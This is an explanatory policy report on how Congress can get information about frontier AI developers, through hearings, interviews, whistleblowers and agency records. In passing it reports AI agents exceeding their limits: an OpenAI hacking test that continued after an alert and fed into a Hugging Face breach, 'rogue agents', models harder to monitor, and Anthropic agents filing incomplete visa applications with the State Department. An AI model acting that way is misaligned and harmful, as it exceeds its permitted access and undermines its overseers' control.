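
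METR has an interest in developers disclosing more, since its work depends on access to their models and records. But the hearing gave reasonable grounds for more disclosure. Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public, and none of the witnesses could say how many there had been. They also could not explain OpenAI's decision to continue the test in June, because METR's review had not covered the company's response and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two years earlier.

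Hawley spent much of the hearing arguing that developers should pay for the damage their agents cause. That is a reasonable use of a hearing ahead of a bill, but he could have discussed liability with a law professor, while only OpenAI could have told him about its decisions.

The New York City Council had more success in getting executives to attend. On 5 October, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified to the council under oath. Its speaker, Julie Menin, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to come only after the council threatened subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena from the city.

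Menin got few answers from the companies at the hearing. When she asked them to quantify the risk of catastrophe, Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said "I don't know," which may have been the honest answer. Council members also asked about researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said that she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Dwyer instead cited the company's policy against retaliation. To learn why the researchers were fired, the council needed a witness who had taken part in the decision.

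### Nearly 12 hours of questioning in private

The most intensive congressional questioning of a technology executive in 2026 was that of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On 1 December he gave a transcribed interview to two House committees investigating how restricted AI chips had reached China. Such interviews are normally voluntary and often unsworn, but Huang answered under oath for nearly 12 hours.

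WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that only the committees' chairs, ranking members and a lawyer from each committee attended Huang's questioning, along with his staff and lawyers. Twelve hours equals 144 five-minute turns. With so few questioners, each could stay on a subject until Huang answered or plainly refused.

By the committees' count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). That is roughly one every three minutes. In *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that he had 27 days to prepare but could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling,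 or why Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The count does not show that Huang was evasive 260 times. The committees' Republican leaders had accused him of "willful blindness", and their total includes every question, whether or not a chief executive should know the answer. Huang repeatedly said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance. Some of Huang's ignorance may therefore have been genuine, though it is odd that he did not find out more in 27 days.

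The committees could check this the next day, when Teter testified to them. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), lawmakers said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang. In a public hearing, two executives from one company might sit side by side and defer to each other. Separate interviews make it harder for them to keep their accounts consistent, even if their lawyers have prepared them together.

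The committees also released a transcript within three days, so others could check the members' accounts. WXXI News reported on the evening of the interview that Huang had regularly deleted messages, including some with President Trump. According to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026), however, the transcript shows that he admitted routinely deleting messages but said he could not recall whether he had deleted those with the president.

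On 3 December, Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee for more than three hours and gave his clearest answer on smuggling: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In the House interview, he had said only that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. KPBS adds that much of the private transcript was familiar by the time it came out, since members had already described it and the senators had covered similar ground.

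The public hearing was therefore more productive than its length would suggest, but the senators could already draw on two days of private testimony, at least as members had described it to reporters, and on Huang's past statements. In November 2025 he had told an interviewer that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren read this back to him and asked whether it had been true. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he did not answer yes or no but said, "I made statements that were truthful."

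Huang also worded his prepared statement carefully. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it "believed" was diverting them to China. To prove this false, a prosecutor would have to show what Huang believed about what his company believed. Legislators would do better to ask which employees had raised concerns about a customer, when they raised them, and whether sales continued afterwards.

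A committee investigating OpenAI could use the same method but interview people in a more sensible order. It could start with the on-call staff who saw no need to stop the test on 27 June, then interview the managers who approved its restart, and leave Altman until last. By then, members would know what his staff had told him and could show him the messages.

Private questioning has drawbacks. Members and their lawyers must spend days preparing, the public has to wait, and the chair controls who takes part. The House Intelligence Committee was excluded, although its ranking member, Jim Himes, says in the record kept by Hendrix and Jackson that regular intelligence briefings left it "uniquely positioned" to ask Huang about export controls.

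### Where a public hearing is useful

A public hearing can make it harder for a company to go back on a promise. In his Senate statement, Huang listed a new chief compliance officer, a new board committee on national security and export controls, and software to help detect smuggling, and said that Nvidia would cooperate with any government inquiry into Megaspeed. Nvidia had announced the compliance post the day before his House interview. The company faced other pressures too, but the timing suggests that the approaching testimony helped prompt the announcement.

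Frontier developers could make similarly specific promises, such as to give a committee a full count of their incidents by a certain date. Members would then need to restate the promise in a question for the record. Otherwise, they may not find out that a company broke its promise until the next incident.

Hearings can also help settle requests for documents. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang promised the House committees that he would preserve his messages from then on. Two days later, the Senate Banking chair, Tim Scott, announced he would demand that Nvidia keep all relevant records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Neither step recovers messages that Huang had already deleted.

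A scheduled hearing also gives the chair leverage. A company may hand over missing records in the week before, or agree to a private interview, to avoid a public argument over them. The same committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. No frontier developer has publicly faced both a fixed hearing date and a backup subpoena, so it is hard to know how much one would concede to avoid them.

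Representative Ted Lieu has argued for a House select committee that could hold regular public hearings on AI. Lieu (2025) wanted it to have a dedicated staff and the power to put witnesses under oath. The staff may matter more, because someone has to read the documents and conduct private interviews before members can make good use of their five minutes of questioning.

Public attention also helps when an outside body has already produced the evidence. Senator Maggie Hassan plans AI safety hearings in the new Congress, after the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got four popular chatbots to produce information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* reports that OpenAI said the investigators had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that its safeguards had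 since improved. At a hearing, Hassan could ask OpenAI's witness to answer yes or no on whether the company will let the investigators repeat the test on its current model.

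## Employees and whistleblowers as a source

Jensen Huang said 260 times that he did not know or could not recall, according to the two House committees that questioned him. Lower-level employees can often fill such gaps. Someone who was on call at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff let the hacking test continue, could tell a committee where the alert appeared, who replied and what the company calls the incident file. Committee staff could then request that file by name, and would notice if the company left it out.

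Insiders can also contradict a company's prepared answer. In a July 2024 letter, five senators asked OpenAI whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity. Two months later, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A committee could check that claim against access records, but it could not check most of OpenAI's reply to the senators in a similar way.

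Public warnings from employees can draw legislators' attention to AI risks. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of playing with people's lives, according to Mediafax. Within days, members of both parties were promoting AI proposals. A policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* said that most politicians had never "actually heard from a researcher." Senator Josh Hawley mentioned such warnings when he opened his investigation of OpenAI, as Solender and Curi reported. But investigators can do little with a warning about the future until someone asks the person what they saw.

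### How a disclosure reaches a committee

An employee would be wise to first consult a lawyer, who can work out which laws apply and what the employee may lawfully copy. The lawyer can also approach a committee without naming the client. Many committees take tips through an online form or a dedicated address, and any member's office can receive one. A committee chair can follow up with a subpoena, but a minority member may be able to do little more than write a letter. The House has an Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises House offices on handling disclosures but does not investigate them.

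Before hearing the details, committee staff should agree with the source on who may know their name and whether staff may share the information with the other political party, an agency or the company. In the interview, staff separate what the source saw from what colleagues told them, and ask which records would confirm the account. At this stage, knowing where a document is kept is often more useful than having a copy, because the source may break a confidentiality agreement by copying it, while the committee can openly ask the company for it.

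If a source is willing to talk but worried about a claim for breach of contract, the committee chair can issue a "friendly" subpoena. The source is then legally required to testify, which is a much better defense against such a claim than having testified voluntarily. The Speech or Debate Clause protects members and their aides when they use the information in legislative work, but it does not protect the source.

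Insiders can also report concerns to state officials. In September, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Congress would not automatically see complaints submitted through the portal.

### Where existing protection stops

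No federal law specifically protects AI employees who report a danger. Many states prohibit retaliation, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* adds that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud or violations of securities rules. The act covers reports to members and committees of Congress. A Google employee could rely on it if the company had misled investors about a model's safety, but an employee of a privately held developer usually could not.

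Small gaps in a whistleblower law's definitions can exclude many people. Two senators complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Many of the dismissed cases came from employees of private subsidiaries of public companies.

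The larger gap concerns dangers that break no law. Suppose a researcher believes that an unreleased model is running experiments inside the company with too little monitoring. No federal law forbids this, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations. Federal trade-secret law similarly lets people disclose secrets to officials in confidence only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The researcher could therefore lose their job, and perhaps be sued, for telling Congress about the risks it finds hardest to foresee.

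A possible exception is section 4712 of Title 41, which protects employees of federal contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to Congress. Several frontier developers sell to federal agencies, so their employees might be covered. It is unclear whether the danger would have to be connected to the federal contract.

### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

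In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who testified at Hawley's hearing two years later, refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. Sayidali et al. report that the company backed down after press coverage.

That June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter about such agreements. The signers wanted companies to stop using the agreements, to give employees an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against anyone who went public after those channels failed. Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, quotes their argument that employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

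OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has a rule against impeding people who want to report to it. They alleged that the company's severance, nondisclosure and employment agreements could penalise staff for going to regulators. According to ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands*, the complaint also alleged that OpenAI made employees waive their right to federal whistleblower compensation.

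OpenAI replied that it had cancelled the non-disparagement terms in May. Bloomberg reported that its letter to the senators made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Cancelling the terms also did not show what else the earlier contracts said. Senator Charles Grassley's staff had asked for the contracts, but Press Herald reported in early August that OpenAI had not supplied them. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint.

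### The dismissals of 2026

On 1 October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research. The three said that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders.

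KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the company fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

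In its first statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company later said that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

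Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI disputed their dismissals in an open letter, saying that board members and senior executives had known about their outside contacts. They also denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's harder-to-monitor models, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They worried that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

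Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. OpenAI may be unable to describe a breach without revealing the information it wants to protect, but it could still give the researchers written reasons. A committee could ask for the policies in force at the time, the findings of the internal investigation and the messages in which executives approved contact with METR. It could also ask whether employees who had shared similar material kept their jobs. METR, which declined to comment to the press, would have its own copies of whatever Korbak sent.

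The dispute resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers to get feedback, and that he had previously warned the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his warning had led to his dismissal.

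Twenty House Democrats, including Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman about the 2026 dismissals. Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight exists. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and no committee has announced that it will interview the dismissed researchers. Interviewing them would be worthwhile whatever the reason for their dismissal, because two of them may know things about the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI left out of its answers. From January, a Democratic chair could offer them friendly subpoenas.

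### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and California's law

Grassley and five senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a House version. The table compares the bill's text with the whistleblower sections of SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

| | Federal bill | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
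| Who has protection | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | Security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model; breaches of federal law involving AI; failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the act; a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk |
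| To whom | Regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, and managers | California's attorney general, "a federal authority", managers, and some colleagues with power to investigate |
| Remedies | Getting the job back, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Court orders against the employer and legal costs, in addition to remedies under other state laws |
| Internal channel | None required | Large developers must provide an anonymous one |

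The federal bill would be a clear improvement on SB 53 for Congress. SB 53 does not define "a federal authority", so a company could argue that the term excludes a congressional committee. SB 53 also sets a high threshold for danger. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who had reported the June alert at OpenAI might have struggled to meet that threshold.

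California's law has advantages too. It requires employers to tell employees about their rights, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains. Employees who don't know that a confidentiality clause is unenforceable may obey it. The federal bill would stop contracts from overriding its protections, but Gitau and colleagues want it to also forbid companies from using agreements to discourage reports.

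Their main objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they argue would require a whistleblower to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. After the alert of 5 July, for example, OpenAI took a service offline and resumed its tests two days later, which a company could call an appropriate response. They may overstate the difficulty, because the bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that the conduct qualifies, even if that belief is wrong. Still, removing the phrase would give companies less to dispute.

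The bill would make retaliation easier to prove. Employers can usually give another reason for firing someone. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under the bill, an employee in such a dispute would only have to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway.

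Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years to sue. But it borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law that gives employees only 90 days to file a complaint, so someone who waited longer might never reach court. Drafters could fix this by stating a longer deadline for complaints.

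Neither the bill nor SB 53 would clearly have protected Korbak for talking to METR, because neither lists outside evaluators among those who can receive a report. Evaluators' own employees would also have trouble using the bill against a developer they don't work for. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public model under a written agreement. They also propose including equity among the remedies, which could matter more than back pay to someone in Kokotajlo's position.

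The bill has wide support but has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups sent a letter of support to the chair of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, to which the bill was referred. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in November. The House version has not had a markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, and neither has a broader House package that includes support for AI whistleblowers. These bills will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them by then.

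The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would create a federal system of safety frameworks and outside checks, has no whistleblower protection in its original form. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations of the new rules. The omission is serious because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company gave an auditor incomplete records. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed, and it is unclear whether the revision adds a reporting channel.

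### Checking an insider's account and protecting the source

Most insiders see only part of a company. Korbak presumably knows what METR received, but he may not know who approved the restart of the tests. A researcher who reports that managers ignored a warning may have missed action they took elsewhere. Committee staff should look for a second person with independent knowledge, or a record made at the time, before treating such a claim as fact.

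Legislators also need to separate what employees have observed from what they forecast. In 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance of human-level AI by 2027 at 50 per cent, and said there was a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Other experts thought such fears were badly exaggerated. Senators could not check those numbers, but they could verify his account of the exit agreement by reading it.

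A fired employee may well have a grievance, and the company's lawyers will point it out. Committee staff should ask early about the grievance and about any lawsuit or shares that give the person a financial interest. An angry source can still be right, and a log or a dated email is equally good evidence no matter who told the committee about it.

Committees can easily expose a source by accident. If only four people saw a message about a test, and a committee quotes it in a request, the company can narrow its search to those four. It would be safer to ask for every message about the test over a longer period, for example between 26 June and 7 July, and safer still to send similar requests to several developers. Staff should keep the source's name in a separate file that very few people can open, and remove hidden identifying data from documents before sharing them.

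Some material is dangerous in itself, such as a working method for breaking into software or detailed results from biological weapons tests. Staff should ask for a description first, and take the full document only if they can store it offline and have an expert who can read it. Classified information must go to people with the right clearance, over approved systems. A committee that can't meet these conditions should help the source find one that can.

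## Information held by agencies, states and outside evaluators

Federal agencies, state governments, foreign regulators and private evaluators all receive information from frontier developers, so when an insider tells a committee which record to ask for, the developer may not be the only one that has it. Congress has its strongest claim to the files held by federal agencies, but developers supply most of that information voluntarily. The laws that require regular reports from developers are those of California, New York and the European Union.

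| Holder | What it receives | Duty and timing | Can Congress get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Access to some models for testing | Voluntary agreements; mostly around major releases | A committee can request results, but CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026 |
| National Security Agency (NSA) and others, under the June 2026 executive order | Early access to models with advanced hacking abilities | Voluntary; up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Probably only in classified form |
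| Auditors under the September 2026 accord | Evidence about a company's internal controls | Voluntary; companies are to hire them by 31 December | Nobody has promised Congress the findings, but a committee can ask for them |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents about safety incidents and risks to consumers | Compulsory; whenever the FTC demands them | A committee can request them, and the FTC must tell the company |
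| Commerce Department's export office | Licence applications | Compulsory; one for each licence | Yes, if the chair or ranking member of the right committee asks |
| Defense Department steering committee | Its own findings on future AI | One report, due by 31 January 2027 | Yes, and the unclassified part will be public |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical incidents; summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Compulsory; incidents within 15 days, summaries normally every three months | The state may share the incident reports; its power to share the summaries is less clear |
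| New York's Department of Financial Services | Incident reports | Compulsory from 1 January 2027; within 72 hours | Only if the state agrees |
| State attorneys general | Answers and documents from OpenAI | Compulsory under a subpoena; case by case | Only if they agree, which is unlikely during an investigation |
| METR and similar evaluators | Models, transcripts and interviews | Whatever the developer agrees to | Published reports; otherwise by invitation or subpoena |
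| UK AI Security Institute | Access to models, often before release | Voluntary | Published results; Congress cannot compel a foreign government |
| European Commission | Incident reports and answers to its questions | Compulsory | Not by right |

### What agencies can withhold from Congress

The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies keep trade secrets, classified material and some investigative records from the public, but it "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". An official who doesn't want to give Congress a developer's test results may still reply that the act exempts them from disclosure.

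The Justice Department has long held that this wording protects requests from a committee or its chair, and that an agency may treat a member who writes alone like any other citizen. Members in the minority have one other option, a 1928 law that lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information from an agency. The courts have not settled whether they can enforce such a request. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on the question, but the members who sued dropped it in 2023.

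The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is one of two statutes that give committees a firmer claim to particular files. It requires the Commerce Department to give licence applications and other export records to a committee with jurisdiction if its chair or ranking member asks. The committee may publish confidential material only if its full membership decides that secrecy is against the national interest. It is unclear whether Brian Mast used this law to get the chip records he released in November, but he and the ranking Democrat on his committee could both have done so. Even these records have limits, because an approval does not mean that chips have shipped. Lau and colleagues note that none of the chips Commerce had approved by May had shipped by then.

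The FTC's statute similarly lets it give confidential company documents to a committee, although it must immediately tell the company about the request.

The export law might also cover files about AI models. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues questioned the administration about how it judges a model's risk to national security, partly in response to its treatment of Anthropic, which had been under export controls for a time. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, criticizes the standards as opaque, and CyberScoop quotes the senators' argument that the executive must keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses authority Congress delegated. If Commerce imposed those controls under the 2018 act, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, could simply request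 the file.

Several things limit what agencies share with Congress. Congressional staff need security clearances to read classified test results. Agencies commonly refuse to open the files of a current investigation, since a leak could help its target. The president can claim executive privilege over advice from his staff. Officials may also cite trade secret laws or a nondisclosure agreement with the developer, though such an agreement cannot override Congress's powers. Congressional staff should ask for the agreement first, because it will show what the agency receives and what the company thinks it has been promised.

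### CAISI's tests

CAISI ought to be the committees' best federal source. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing, responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations. Since the evaluations are unclassified, CAISI could send them to any committee without the need for clearances or secure rooms. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in August 2024, giving the government access to major new models before and after release, but no law requires developers to sign one.

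Outsiders have been able to see much less of CAISI's model testing in 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed details of its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website in May without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

Members of both parties objected. On 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let publication resume (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Both men reasonably asked about publication, but a committee could ask for every assessment completed since June, including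 drafts, without CAISI publishing anything.

Some of CAISI's work remains. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models and found that they answered most questions even when they recognised that the information could be misused. A private partner can evidently still publish, and a committee could ask Scale for each model's results.

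CAISI may also be unable to do enough work to make requesting it worthwhile. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. Transformer reports that the British institute has nearly six times the budget and more than three times the staff. CAISI's director lost his job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now filling in.

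Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others argue that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money. Congress could check for softened findings fairly easily by comparing draft assessments with the final versions and asking who requested each change.

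In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A permanent office would be harder for the White House to sideline. Requiring CAISI to send the committees each finished assessment would help Congress at least as much as the extra funding.

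### Early access under the June order

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models. Under the framework, a developer can let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

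The order therefore covers much less than Congress needs to know. A model that could help design a biological weapon, or that does much of a developer's research, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The government also gets access only when a release is planned, so it would probably not have seen the research prototype behind the Hugging Face breach, even if OpenAI had taken part in good faith.

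The order does not mention reports to Congress. It calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms to protect the companies, and rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence. *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026) notes that the NSA director also helps decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A member of Congress who wants to know how much the companies agreed to provide would first have to request the text.

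The intelligence committees are in the best position to ask for the NSA's assessments of commercial AI models, because they oversee the agency. By law, intelligence agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, although an agency could argue that testing a commercial product isn't an intelligence activity. If the committees get the assessments, they will have trouble sharing them with the Commerce Committee members who are drafting safety laws. One solution is to ask for an unclassified summary of each assessment that gives its date, how long the NSA had access to the model and whether it wanted changes.

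The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen the order and argues against relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Congress currently has to trust both the companies and the agencies without such evidence.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks, starting with internal controls and an internal team to make sure they work. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for some of these checks. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its controls and will "aim" to have an independent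 board committee review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The announced steps should produce documents that a congressional committee could request in February, including the auditor's contract, the auditor's first findings and the minutes of the board committee, although none of the steps involves sending anything to Congress. The contract is the one to read first, because it will show which models the auditor can examine and whether the company can edit the findings. A company can meet the deadline by hiring an auditor only to check that policies exist, but it won't learn from that audit whether its models are safe.

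Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the promise of outside auditors and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so it would gain from stricter rules about who can do them. But the question is a good one, because each company can apparently choose its own auditor. Members of Congress who want to make the audits compulsory can quote the signatories' joint statement, which, according to Roll Call, accepts that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

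The White House Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days, until about 1 February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force, and Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) says it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton wants a timely process for companies to report incidents, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force is considering making this reporting mandatory. Any incident reports might go only to the executive branch unless Congress requires otherwise.

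To explain the need for reporting, Clayton pointed to Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Congress could also get information about such incidents from the affected agencies, which have their own server records and can say when they noticed the activity and when the company contacted them. The committees that oversee the State Department could request this information without Anthropic's help. It would also be useful for them to know if the department noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted it.

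Congress may still struggle to get much information from the Force, because Clayton's intelligence office has recently had a poor record of sharing it. NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that the office briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to lawmakers in June 2025 and again in January 2026, after accusing them of leaking. Both episodes happened under Clayton's predecessor and had nothing to do with AI. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have written to Clayton to urge a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Cantwell is in line to chair the committee, which should help Congress get information.

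If an agency refuses a committee's request, Congress's control over funding and nominations is usually more effective than contempt or a lawsuit. The Government Accountability Office also has a legal right to agency records, so a committee could ask it to examine how CAISI and the NSA have used their access to models. Such a review often takes a year or more, so it is better suited to assessing whether the system works than to learning about a particular model.

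### The FTC's probe and the defence report

The FTC has the strongest powers of any federal agency now looking at frontier developers. It can demand documents and go to court if a company refuses. CNA reported on 1 October that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs over the dangers their technology poses to consumers. The agency may well obtain the staff messages and full incident list that OpenAI did not give Representative Greg Casar.

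A committee probably won't see these documents soon, because the FTC has good reason to protect an open investigation, and such cases can last for years. Meanwhile, the committee could ask for the text of the demands, the list of companies that received them and the dates each company replied. It could reuse the FTC's questions in its own subpoena, which would help because FTC lawyers have presumably spent weeks working out which records exist.

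The FTC's independence is a further concern. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a White House project that depends on the cooperation of companies he is investigating. He may still investigate them rigorously, but if the FTC closes the case quietly, Congress should ask to see the staff's recommendation.

Only one of the federal documents due this winter must go to Congress by law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* requires the deputy defense secretary to send the defense committees a report by 31 January 2027. The department must publish everything except any classified annex. The report is relevant to foresight because the steering committee's job is to look ahead at more advanced AI, including systems that might match human abilities.

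The steering committee has no power to demand a developer's training plans or test results, and its mandate ends on 31 December 2027. Members should check how much of the report relies on information that companies supplied privately and how much on public forecasts. The report's format is still a good model because it has a fixed date, a named official, a public version and a separate annex for secret material.

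### What the states collect

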